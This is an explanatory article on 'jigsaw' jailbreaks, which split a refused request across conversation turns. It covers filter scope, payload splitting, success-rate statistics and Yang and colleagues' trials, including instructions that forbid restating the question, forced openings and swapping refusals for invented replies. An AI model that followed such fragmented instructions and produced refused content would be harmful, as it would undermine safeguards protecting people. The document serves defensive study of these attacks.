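# Jailbreaks that split a harmful request across conversation turns

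## How a chat model and its filters read a conversation

A chat model is a large language model (LLM) that its developer has adapted to answer messages. An LLM is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers also train chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) notes that much of the research on jailbreaks has looked at attacks that fit into a single message and reply. People mostly use chat models in conversations, though, which give an attacker more than one message to work with. A conversation consists of turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply.

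In a jigsaw attack, the attacker cuts the wording of a refused request into fragments, each harmless when read alone, and sends them over several turns. The attacker then asks the model to join the fragments (called reassembly here) and answer the question they form. Whether the attack succeeds depends a good deal on how much of the conversation each safeguard reads, which varies widely.

### What reaches the model

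A chat model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers whose programs use the Claude models, describes the connection as "stateless." To continue a conversation, the program resends the full history with the new message at the end. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests the same way. At turn five, then, the model receives the first four turns and the fifth message as one long text, and a fragment from turn one is as available to it as the newest message.

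Both companies can also store the history on their own servers. With Anthropic's "message threads", still in beta, later requests carry only the new messages. OpenAI lets a developer link each request to the previous reply by an identifier. The model still reads just as much text when the history is stored this way, so OpenAI bills all the earlier input in a linked chain as input again. The limit is the context window, the largest amount of text a model can handle in one request. For one 2024 version of GPT-4o that was 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a handful of short fragments would use.

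When a business runs a safeguard between its own application and the model provider, how much of the conversation the safeguard can check depends on where the history is stored. If every request includes the whole conversation, the safeguard can check all of it. If the provider stores the history, the safeguard receives only the newest message unless it keeps its own copy. History sent to the provider may also not be genuine, since Anthropic, for example, lets developers insert "synthetic" replies that Claude never wrote.

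### Refusal training and filters

*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early study of ChatGPT's defences, listed three ways a provider can handle malicious requests: filter the prompts, filter the outputs, or train the model to reply with useless text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in 2026 shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes similar defences, naming trained refusals and separate safety classifiers as layers. It adds "offline" detection, which examines the traffic afterwards.

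Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, typically with examples that pair such a request with a refusal. The model decides whether to refuse as it writes its reply, not in a separate step beforehand. The reply draws on the whole conversation, but the training examples may not have taught the model to use all of it when deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports gains over the previous model in cases where the danger lies in the broader context rather than in an explicit request, so developers evidently treat recognizing such danger as something a model can be better or worse at.

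A filter, or guardrail, is a separate program or model that checks text and can block it. An input filter checks what the user has sent before the model answers. An output filter checks the reply, either once it is complete or while the model is still writing it. If it checks during writing, it can cut the reply off partway. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic runs several classifiers at once alongside a conversation; when one flags something, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's response, and it stops the response altogether only in a narrow set of cases. Filters are usually part of the hosted service, as *Jigsaw Puzzles* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) points out, so a model that anyone can download, such as Llama-3.1-70B, has to rely mainly on its refusal training.

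### One message, one conversation, many conversations

Designers choose how much text a filter reads. At message scope, the filter reads only one message or reply and makes a per-turn judgment. At conversation scope, it reads everything said so far and can make a conversation-level judgment. At linked scope, a monitoring system compares several conversations over days or weeks, from one account or from accounts that seem to belong together.

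Message scope is attractive because it is cheaper to run. A filter that rereads the whole conversation from the start at every turn will have read the opening message five times by turn five. Anthropic writes that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens while limiting both computing costs and the number of harmless exchanges they disrupt.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the clearest case for linked scope. It argues that the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and discarding the data immediately is not enough. Anthropic therefore kept customers' data for 30 days, starting with its Fable 5 model. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept, and the company responded with a scheme that lets them store the data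 in their own cloud accounts while automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic. An older Anthropic technique summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate.

Monitoring at this scope can lead to a warning or a closed account, but it will often come too late to stop the first harmful answer. It can still affect later answers. For example, OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk.

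### The blueberry pie

Suppose a toy assistant's maker has forbidden it to discuss blueberry pie. If a user asks outright how to bake one, the assistant refuses. Another user sends "How do I bake a", "blue", "berry" and "pie" in four turns, gets a brief acknowledgement each time, and in the fifth turn asks the assistant to join the pieces and answer the question. The table lists the text each kind of filter receives.

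| Turn | Input filter, message scope | Output filter, message scope | Filter at conversation scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How do I bake a" | an acknowledgement | the first fragment |
| 2 | "blue" | an acknowledgement | two fragments |
| 3 | "berry" | an acknowledgement | three fragments |
| 4 | "pie" | an acknowledgement | all four fragments |
| 5 | a request to join the pieces and answer | a pie recipe | all four fragments, the request to join them and, if it also checks replies, the recipe |

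The input filter at message scope never receives a message that mentions blueberry pie. Four of the messages are harmless fragments, and the fifth does not mention food. Making the filter stricter hardly helps, because a rule against "blue", "berry" or "pie" would also block questions about the sky, strawberries and apple pie. This would raise the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a safeguard wrongly blocks.

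The first response the output filter could catch is the recipe in turn five. If the recipe names blueberries, a crude rule can catch it. If it mentions only "the fruit", it looks like any other pie recipe, and this filter does not read the earlier messages that identify the fruit.

A filter that reads the whole conversation has all four fragments from turn four onwards, before the assistant has answered anything. It needs all four to catch the request, but having them may not be enough. In the transcript, "blue" and "berry" are in different messages with a reply between them, so a plain search for "blueberry" finds nothing, and the filter has to join the fragments itself to catch the request.

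The assistant's refusal training operates on the same text. At turn five the model has every fragment, and it cannot give the right recipe without working out, in some form, which pie the user means. So if it answers anyway, the reason must lie in how it has learned to recognise a forbidden question.

Linked scope adds little in this case because the fragments have to be in one conversation for the model to join them. If a user put "blue" in one chat and "berry" in another, the model couldn't join them unless the product carries memories from chat to chat.

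### Two attacks that resemble it

In gradual escalation, an attacker starts with an innocent topic and moves towards the harmful one in small steps, building on the model's own replies. Crescendo is a well-known example. Against the toy assistant, the attacker would start with fruit desserts in general and narrow the subject after each reply until the assistant was describing the pie.

In sub-question decomposition, the user replaces a harmful question with several complete, harmless-looking questions whose answers together answer the original. In the pie example, the user might ask how to make shortcrust pastry, how to thicken a berry filling and how hot an oven should be, then combine the answers.

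*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) treats the difference between decomposition and the other methods as fundamental because the attacker's goal is different. When an attacker splits up the wording of a request or escalates towards it, the model must still produce the forbidden text in the end, and an output filter may stop it there. With sub-question decomposition, no single reply has to be objectionable. The user can even spread the questions over several chats, because the model never has to combine them. Linked scope is the only one of the three scopes that could bring those separate chats together, though it is of little use against the jigsaw attack.

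### From one prompt to several turns

The idea of splitting a request is older than the jigsaw attack. Kang and colleagues took it from computer security, where attackers break a malicious program into smaller parts, none of which sets off a detector. They called the language-model version payload splitting, and carried it out entirely within one prompt. They showed that ChatGPT could store pieces of text under variable names, join them and act on the result. One harmless demonstration joined a request for a Twitter thread to the words "on inflation".

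Kang and colleagues then tested splitting on 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. All the scams and fake promotions, and three of the five phishing scenarios, got past OpenAI's defences without any attack. Splitting succeeded in eleven of the remaining twelve scenarios (92%). This was a small test of early 2023 defences, and OpenAI patched many of the specific prompts after the researchers reported them, although modified versions still worked.

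The study also argued, by analogy with computing, that an input filter that does not run the model is limited in what it can detect, because the only sure way to find out what a sufficiently complex program will do is to run it. This argument is stronger when the instructions for joining the pieces are elaborate than it is for simple splitting, where a filter could join two strings as easily as the model can.

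Later in 2023 the technique appeared in HackAPrompt, a public competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. They had the harmless aim of making a model print the phrase "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key. Some challenges barred words such as "PWNED" from the input, a rule that splitting the word can get around. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) sorted the methods into 29 techniques in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. They count as payload splitting any prompt that breaks the input into parts and has the model combine and use them, and they note that it is also called "token smuggling" or a "fragmentation concatenation attack".

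In all these cases, the pieces arrived in the same message. An input filter that checks one message at a time received the complete request, awkwardly arranged, and failed to recognise it. If the attacker spreads the pieces over several turns, no single message contains the request, so even a better filter of this kind would not catch it. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the model must track the fragments across turns, and a weaker model may combine them incorrectly.

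Kang and colleagues had already used a series of prompts in an attack that built up a fictional scene step by step. Those prompts were whole sentences, and the method is closer to gradual escalation than to splitting. Their paper also describes splitting, but in a separate attack that does not use several turns.

The term "payload splitting" has since widened. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) define it as spreading malicious content over several inputs that seem harmless. Their example is a set of instructions scattered through the sections of résumés that a screening program summarises together. Readers of recent work therefore have to check whether the pieces came in one message or in many.

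### Two ways of counting success

Researchers who test these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw out a harmful answer. For a jigsaw attack, one attempt is a whole conversation, however many turns it takes. Researchers usually make several attempts at each question, so they can count successes in two quite different ways.

Suppose someone tests the toy assistant with four forbidden questions, on blueberry pie, tart, crumble and jam, and makes five attempts at each. The pie question succeeds three times, the tart and crumble questions succeed once each, and the jam question never succeeds. The success rate per attempt is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The success rate per question is 3 out of 4, or 75%, because a question counts as a success if any of its five attempts works. If all five successes had been on the pie question, both rates would be 25%.

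If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 25%, five attempts give a 76% chance. The chance rises quickly with more attempts, even when *p* is tiny. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts.

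They chose 392 because a published comparison had reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for another, but had used the best of 392 sampled responses per question for the first and a single response for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful prompts with no jailbreak, 50 times each and with the randomness of its answers turned up, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. They show that many of those prompts were not really harmful, so the 83% is little evidence of how dangerous the model was, but it does show how much repetition alone can raise a success rate.

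Both counts are valid. The rate per question matters to an attacker who can keep opening new conversations, while a comparison between two models or two attacks requires the same number of tries for each. Yang and colleagues report both rates for their jigsaw attack, with five attempts at each of 189 questions, so their per-question figures should not be compared with another study's single-try results.

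## Why judging turns one at a time can miss the request

A filter that checks each message separately gives "blue" the same score whether the next message is "berry" or "sky". So no filter of this kind, however accurate, can block the blueberry question when it is split across messages without also blocking harmless conversations.

### One score per turn, one for the whole

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a definition that makes the argument easy to state. In notation close to theirs, a conversation *C* is a sequence of turns *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ. Its label *y*(*C*) is 1 if the conversation as a whole breaks the rules and 0 otherwise. A per-turn filter computes a score *g*(*t*ᵢ) from turn *i* alone and blocks the turn if the score reaches a threshold τ. A conversation-level filter computes *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁), a score for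 the turn given everything before it, and blocks at a threshold θ. The failure they describe occurs when three conditions hold:

- *y*(*C*) = 1, so the conversation is harmful;
- *g*(*t*ᵢ) < τ for every turn, so the per-turn filter blocks nothing;
- there is some *G* that reaches θ at least once during the conversation.

The last condition is met if a suitable *G* exists, even if no one has built it. In the pie example, *G* could stay low for "How do I bake a", "blue" and "berry", then rise sharply at "pie", which completes the question.

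A filter that scores each turn separately cannot block the blueberry conversation without also blocking some harmless ones, because each of the attacker's five messages could also occur in a harmless conversation. "Blue" might answer a question about a favourite colour, and "berry" might be a crossword solution. Someone might send "How do I bake a", "cherry" and "pie" separately and ask the assistant to join the pieces and answer. To let all these conversations through, the filter must score each of the five messages below τ, so it lets the blueberry conversation through too. More training data would not help, because the filter's inputs are identical in the two cases.

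So far the argument covers only the user's messages. Mishra and colleagues count the model's reply as part of the turn, so a recipe that mentions blueberries can raise *g*(*t*₅) above τ. If the recipe refers only to "the fruit", it would also be a good answer about cherry pie, so the argument still applies.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result about AI agents and the capabilities they hold. Suppose that anyone who has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can obtain a forbidden capability *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe, but two such agents together can obtain *f*. This can happen only if there is a rule that requires two or more capabilities together. If one capability were always enough to unlock the next, any dangerous combination would contain a capability that was dangerous by itself. Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges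 that logicians and security researchers have long known the phenomenon, but also found such rules in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools.

### The cost of stricter thresholds

An operator could lower τ until some fragment sets off the filter, but this would also interrupt more harmless conversations, especially long ones. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless turns, independently of one another. It would then interrupt 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, of harmless eight-turn conversations. If a lower threshold raised the per-turn rate to 5%, that share would rise to 33.7%. To keep the share to 1%, the operator would need a per-turn rate of about one in 800, which would normally mean raising τ and missing more fragments.

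In practice, errors tend to cluster. Someone asking about chemistry homework may set off the filter several times in one conversation, while someone planning a holiday never does. At a 1% per-turn rate, clustering can reduce the share of flagged conversations from 7.7% towards 1%, but most of the blocking then affects the same groups of users.

A filter could also save the fragments and test them in combination. Seven fragments have 2⁷ − 1 = 127 non-empty subsets, and twenty have more than a million. If the filter had to try every order as well, seven fragments would give 13,699 arrangements.

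All this testing is unnecessary, because the attacker has to tell the model which pieces to join and in what order. Those instructions are in the transcript, so a filter that reads the whole transcript once gets both the pieces and the directions for assembling them. Similarly, in Spera's framework, a single pass through the rules finds everything that a given set of capabilities can reach, without trying the subsets.

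A filter that reads the full text can still miss a harmful request if it cannot carry out the steps needed to recover it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast prompt filter can reliably catch such requests. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a fixed, fairly large amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The model opens the puzzle and obeys, while a filter that runs significantly faster than the model cannot even detect that there is an instruction inside. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Their result does not prevent a filter from catching plain splitting, because joining "blue" to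 "berry" takes almost no computation.

### Why the model answers

A per-turn filter misses the split request because it checks each turn separately. The model receives every turn, so missing context cannot explain why it answers. Letting the filter check the whole conversation therefore does not fix the weakness in the model itself.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and both could apply here. One, which they called mismatched generalization, is that a model learns language from a huge variety of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Their example was Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests written in Base64, and it answered some that it refused in plain English. They put payload splitting in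 the same category. The model can put a split word back together, but its safety training probably contained only whole words.

Wei and colleagues called the other reason "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, but a reply that starts that way is unlikely to continue with a refusal. The method worked on 22% of 32 prompts, compared with 6% when the prescribed opening was "Hello!". Rules against using common refusal phrases worked on 25%, and the opposite rules worked on none.

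A jigsaw attack both breaks up the wording and tells the model how to respond. Yang and colleagues emphasise the wording most. They say that existing defences usually look for explicitly harmful words, and that if the model wrote out the joined question, those words would enter the conversation and could trigger a refusal. Their attack therefore tells the model to answer without writing the question out. It also prescribes how the answer must begin, much as in the experiment with GPT-4, although they intended this mainly to get past output filters.

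Later research supports the idea that refusal depends on how a request is phrased. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) reported that rewording a harmful request as a question about how people did something in the past was often enough to get an answer from leading models, including GPT-4o. The experimenters allowed 20 rewordings of each request, which made success more likely than with a single try. The questions stated their subject openly in one message, so hidden words cannot explain the result. Questions in the future tense worked less well, which suggests that the models treated questions about the past as less harmful than questions about the future. If so, they were responding to a question's apparent purpose as well as its vocabulary. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports support for mismatched generalization,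 from attacks that combine several techniques.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports causal evidence for competing objectives inside two models. Deng, Yang and colleagues took a phrase that prompts the model to start answering and moved it from inside the user's message to just after the marker that ends the message. This made harmful answers much more frequent. They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In Llama 2, the jailbreak succeeded on 16% of requests from one standard set. Amplifying three heads that promote refusal reduced this to 4.4%, and amplifying three that promote continuation raised it to 64.2%. Both models have only about 7 billion parameters, and users of ordinary chat products cannot normally place text after that marker. A tendency to continue text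 is also only part of what makes a model follow instructions.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Wei and colleagues could not examine the internal activity of the commercial models they tested. More recent studies of open models distinguish recognising that a request is harmful from acting on that recognition. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and found one signal for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. An attack that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal instead. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both, so the prompt registered much like a harmless one.

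The harm signal returned as the model wrote its answer, strongly after the persona and rewording attacks and moderately after the code disguise, but by then the model was already committed to answering. Chua and colleagues did not test split requests. The code disguise is probably the closest comparison, because it also requires the model to reconstruct what the user wants. If the comparison holds, a model under a jigsaw attack would fail to recognise the request as harmful while reading it and partly recognise it while answering.

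Other evidence suggests that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. According to *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), safety features in a model's middle layers remain substantially active even when an attack gets past refusal. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied models that skip some layers to save computation. Even when harmful intent was detectable in the earlier layers, running or skipping a single later layer could determine whether the answer was safe.

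### Harmful wholes made of permissible parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe how a user can get a forbidden text past a filter by splitting it into permissible expressions. The user asks for each expression in a separate conversation and then assembles the whole. A filter can confirm that each output is permissible, but it has no access to the other pieces or to the structure that combines them. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests "Mosaic Prompts" and consider defending against them futile in most cases, because any text can be broken down into permissible units, if necessary into single letters, and a model that could not output letters would be useless.

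This describes sub-question decomposition very well, since the user combines the pieces. The argument is much weaker against a jigsaw attack, where the model joins the pieces, so they and *S* are all in one transcript. The pieces are also parts of the question, not the answer. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user who knows how to arrange single letters into a forbidden text must already have that text. Similarly, someone who cuts up the blueberry question already knows the question and gains nothing when the model reassembles it. The user wants the recipe, which the model still has to produce. A per-turn input filter does face the problem that Glukhov and colleagues describe, but only because its designers gave it one message at a time.

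Their theorem about disguised outputs applies better here. If a model can follow instructions to transform its answer, for instance by encrypting it, any innocent-looking output might be a forbidden text that the user can decode. A filter that sees only the output cannot rule this out, so in the worst case it must permit everything or nothing. The recipe for "the fruit" is a mild case of such disguise, but the transcript contains the messages that identify the fruit. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem would not apply to "global" censorship, which considers inputs and outputs together, but they did not study it. They expected such methods to remain vulnerable to Mosaic Prompts and limited by the general impossibility of predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Neither objection is strong when the task is to join four short strings from one conversation.

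### Three predictions

A capable filter that reads the whole conversation should catch the attack, because the transcript contains the fragments, their order and the instruction to join them. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. Plain splitting requires less of the filter, which only has to join the pieces and recognise the resulting question. If capable filters with the full transcript missed the attack about as often as per-turn filters, judging turns one at a time could not be the main reason for the miss.

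**Making the joined request explicit should restore refusal.** Someone could test this by having the model write out the full question before answering. If refusal training depends on explicit wording, the model should then refuse about as often as it does when asked directly. If the instructions to answer override safety instead, refusal should return only partly, because those instructions are still in the conversation.

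Recognising a harmful request may not be enough to make a model refuse it. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models identified harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to classify them, yet often complied with such requests. Prompting them to analyse the user's intent first still left a substantial rate of harmful answers. In one case, a model called a request unethical and illegal and then fulfilled it. The paper attributes this behaviour to training on mathematics and programming, which teaches a model to understand a problem and go straight to solving it.

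**The attack should fail on models too weak to reassemble the request.** Wei and colleagues tested an automated form of payload splitting, with all the pieces in one message. It worked on 34% of prompts with GPT-4 and 59% with Claude v1.3, but failed on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had trouble understanding complex inputs. Yang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes joined the fragments incorrectly and gave an irrelevant answer.

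Harmless tasks also become harder when users spread them over several turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models programming, arithmetic and writing tasks, either whole or in pieces. Performance fell by 39% on average when the pieces arrived over several turns. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Performance fell partly because models answered too early, filled the gaps with guesses and then relied on those guesses. A jigsaw attack tells the model to wait for all the pieces, which should reduce this problem. Repeating every piece in a final message recovered only about half of GPT-4o's loss, so earlier turns can still affect an answer after the user has stated the full task.

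Models' difficulty in piecing together split requests may not protect them for long. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that raised performance on split tasks to 92–100% of the single-turn level. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that systems that look up documents still lose accuracy when a question arrives in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. A model that can't piece together a split request may also still be vulnerable to simpler attacks. One role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

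## Attack trials with split questions

The jigsaw attack takes its name from an October 2024 experiment in which Yang and colleagues split up 189 questions that chat models should refuse and put the pieces to five leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On average, the models gave a harmful answer to 93.76% of the questions at least once in five attempts. The success rate for a single attempt was lower and varied much more, from 52.70% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 93.65% on GPT-4. On GPT-4, most of that success came from the instructions sent with the fragments, and very little came from the splitting.

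### How the experiment worked

The questions covered seven subjects, including fraud, malware, hate speech and violations of privacy. Before each conversation, a language model reworded the question into a standard form, picked out the sensitive words and cut them into pieces. The first message to the target model announced that a question would arrive in fragments and set rules for the answer. The fragments followed, and a final message told the model to answer. The script didn't depend on the model's replies, so the researchers could write all of it in advance, unlike someone using gradual escalation.

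The researchers made five attempts at each question and ran the whole experiment three times, for a total of 2,835 conversations per model. They used Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to judge the replies.

To check this judge, the researchers and GPT-4 each rated 500 of the replies, and a reply counted as harmful only if both rated it harmful. The researchers measured Llama Guard's agreement with these verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was a respectable 0.747 overall. It was 0.830 for GPT-4o's replies and 0.801 for Gemini's, but only 0.627 for GPT-4's and 0.551 for GPT-4o-mini's. The judge was therefore least reliable on two of the models with the highest success rates. Llama Guard wrongly counted some of GPT-4o-mini's partial answers as successes.

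### Per question and per attempt

The last column of this table shows what the rate per question would be if every attempt on a given model had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Success per attempt | Success per question, five attempts | Expected per question with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.70% | 84.83% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.88% | 99.12% | over 99.9% |
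| GPT-4 | 93.65% | 99.65% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.81% | 89.42% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.63% | 95.77% | over 99.9% |

Averaged over the five models, the success rate per attempt is 77.3%, about 16 points below the share of questions on which at least one of five attempts succeeded. Most of this gap exists because each question was tried several times. If Gemini's attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded on almost 98% of questions. The actual figure was about 85%, because the successes were concentrated on some questions and all five attempts failed on others.

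The subject of the question accounts for part of this unevenness. Malware questions worked well on most of the models and poorly on Gemini. GPT-4o was most vulnerable on fraud and malware, and GPT-4 gave a harmful answer on every attempt at a fraud question. An attacker who cares about one question therefore can't estimate the chance of success from an average over 189 questions.

As a baseline, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro the original questions directly, and fewer than 2% of attempts produced a harmful answer. The attack raised that rate more than twenty-five-fold. This comparison shows that the attack works as a whole, but not which part makes it work, because the attack changes the question's form and also adds demands about the answer.

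### Splitting and the accompanying instructions

The rules in the first message told the model not to write out the joined question, required an opening that included a disclaimer, and asked for detailed steps. Yang and colleagues varied the splitting and the rules separately. In one version, they sent the rules and then the whole question in a single turn. In another, they put the sensitive words in their own turns but kept each word whole. They also ran the fully split attack with rules that asked for detailed steps but left out the ban and the required opening. The table gives success per attempt.

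| Model | Whole question, full rules | Sensitive words separate but intact, full rules | Fully split, full rules | Fully split, pared-down rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.81% | 44.51% | 52.70% | 1.80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.73% | 79.93% | 86.88% | 43.92% |
| GPT-4 | 91.64% | 93.63% | 93.65% | 20.85% |
| GPT-4o | 6.56% | 54.74% | 66.81% | 49.95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.62% | 84.66% | 86.63% | 57.99% |

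Splitting the questions made little difference with GPT-4. With the full rules in place, it answered 91.64% of whole questions and 93.65% of split ones. Without most of the rules, the split questions succeeded only about a fifth of the time. So although 93.65% is the highest rate in the table, it is poor evidence that models fail to recognise split requests.

GPT-4o showed nearly the reverse pattern. The rules alone almost never worked on it, splitting raised the success rate by 60 points, and half the attempts still succeeded after the researchers dropped most of the rules. Splitting added 59 points on Llama, but the attack's success rate fell by half when the researchers relaxed the rules. Gemini answered almost nothing without the rules.

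These differences fit Wei and colleagues' two explanations for why safety training fails. GPT-4 behaved as if it had competing objectives, with an instruction about the form of the answer overriding its tendency to refuse. GPT-4o behaved more as if it hadn't learned to refuse requests in this unfamiliar form. This is an interpretation, since the models' training is not public, and both causes may well operate in all five models.

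On GPT-4o, most of the attack's gain came before Yang and colleagues had cut up any words, which casts doubt on their assumption that it works by hiding vocabulary. In the intact-word version, moving the sensitive words into separate turns, like sending "blueberry" whole in its own turn in the pie example, raised the rate from 6.56% to 54.74%. Cutting the words into pieces added another 12 points. A filter that judged messages one at a time could have flagged an intact word, with the usual risk of false positives. GPT-4o mostly answered even though the conversation contained the whole word and everything needed to understand it.

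### Separate turns, one message and an imitation dialogue

The researchers also tested whether using separate turns matters. They sent the same rules and fragments in one message, which is payload splitting in the original sense. They also sent one message formatted as a conversation, in which the user's lines were the fragments and the model's lines were typical acknowledgements collected from the earlier trials.

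The format made a large difference on GPT-4o, where the attack succeeded on 66.81% of attempts over real turns, 10.86% in the single message and 17.57% in the imitation dialogue. The difference was smaller on Gemini, with rates of 52.70%, 35.06% and 44.52% in the same order. GPT-4's rates hardly changed, at 93.65%, 90.48% and 91.96%. On Llama, the attack succeeded slightly less often over separate turns (86.88%) than in the single message (87.87%).

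For GPT-4o, the same fragments were about six times as effective when they came in separate turns. According to Yang and colleagues, putting all the fragments in one prompt tends to trigger the model's safeguards. The imitation dialogue makes the difference more puzzling, because it contained much the same text in the same order, including the acknowledgements between the fragments. But it lacked genuine turn boundaries, which the software around a chat model marks in a way that users can't normally type. GPT-4o may have learned to check the newest message more closely than older ones. In the real conversation, the newest message contained only the request to start.

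A hidden OpenAI filter that checked one message at a time would have produced a similar pattern, but the results for GPT-4o-mini make that explanation less likely. The imitation dialogue succeeded on 89.10% of attempts against this smaller model, slightly more than real turns did, so any such filter can't have covered both OpenAI models equally. The plain single message succeeded on only 38.48%. For GPT-4o-mini, a conversation-like layout seems to have been enough, whether or not the conversation was real.

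Spreading the fragments over several turns instead of sending them all at once made a very large difference on one of the five models, a moderate difference on Gemini, and almost none on the two models where the single message already worked about nine times in ten. These results don't support a general claim that spreading fragments over turns works better.

### When the model writes the question out

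When the researchers lifted the ban on writing out the joined question and kept the other rules, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 66.81% to 32.38% per attempt, and from 89.42% to 72.49% per question. GPT-4o tended to write the question down and then refuse to answer it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the joined question, once part of the conversation, triggered the model's built-in safeguard. The success rate against Gemini also fell steeply, to 28.89%.

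Llama lost only 3.2 points and GPT-4 only 0.6. We can learn little from this about whether an explicit question would have stopped them, because they usually didn't write the question out even when they were allowed to. They kept following the rule about how the answer had to begin.

The GPT-4o result suggests a defence in which the model states in full what the user is asking before it answers. The instruction to do this would have to come from the developer and override anything the user says, because the attack's rules forbid this step. A separate model could also write the restatement and pass it to a filter, which could then judge it as an ordinary question. Either method would make harmless conversations somewhat slower and more expensive.

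The experiment suggests that the model's own refusals would help only partly at best, since about a third of attempts still succeeded. Under the pared-down rules, GPT-4o was equally free to write out the question, yet 49.95% of attempts succeeded, compared with 32.38% when only the ban was lifted. Perhaps it wrote the question out less often without a prescribed opening, or perhaps the compulsory disclaimer made it more likely to refuse once the question was explicit. Permitting a model to write out the question is a weaker test than requiring it to. A trial that required every model to restate the request, with the rest of the script unchanged, would separate these possibilities and better test the prediction that explicit wording restores refusal.

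### Refusals that came early

Models sometimes refused as soon as the last fragment arrived, despite instructions to hold their answer until the final message. They had evidently recognised the request from the conversation as a whole, without being asked to join the pieces.

The researchers then tried replacing such a refusal with an invented reply, with the model appearing ready to continue, and sent the final message as planned. On GPT-4o, this raised success from 66.81% to 86.28% per attempt and from 89.42% to 97.71% per question. The other four models changed by about two percentage points or less. In roughly a fifth of all attempts, then, GPT-4o refused the request but answered it once the refusal had been replaced in the conversation history.

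This variant needs more access than the basic attack because the attacker must rewrite the model's replies. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow that, but a developer whose program resends the full history with each request may be able to do it. A service that uses its own record of the model's replies instead of the client's would block this variant. The 66.81% figure is the better estimate for an ordinary user, and the 86.28% figure is better for someone with programming access to an interface that accepts invented replies.

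### Failures to put the pieces together

Some attempts failed because the model couldn't join the fragments correctly. GPT-4o-mini sometimes made this mistake, and letting it write out the joined question helped it join them correctly, which raised the attack's success rate slightly, from 86.63% to 88.57%. Letting GPT-4o do the same led it to refuse.

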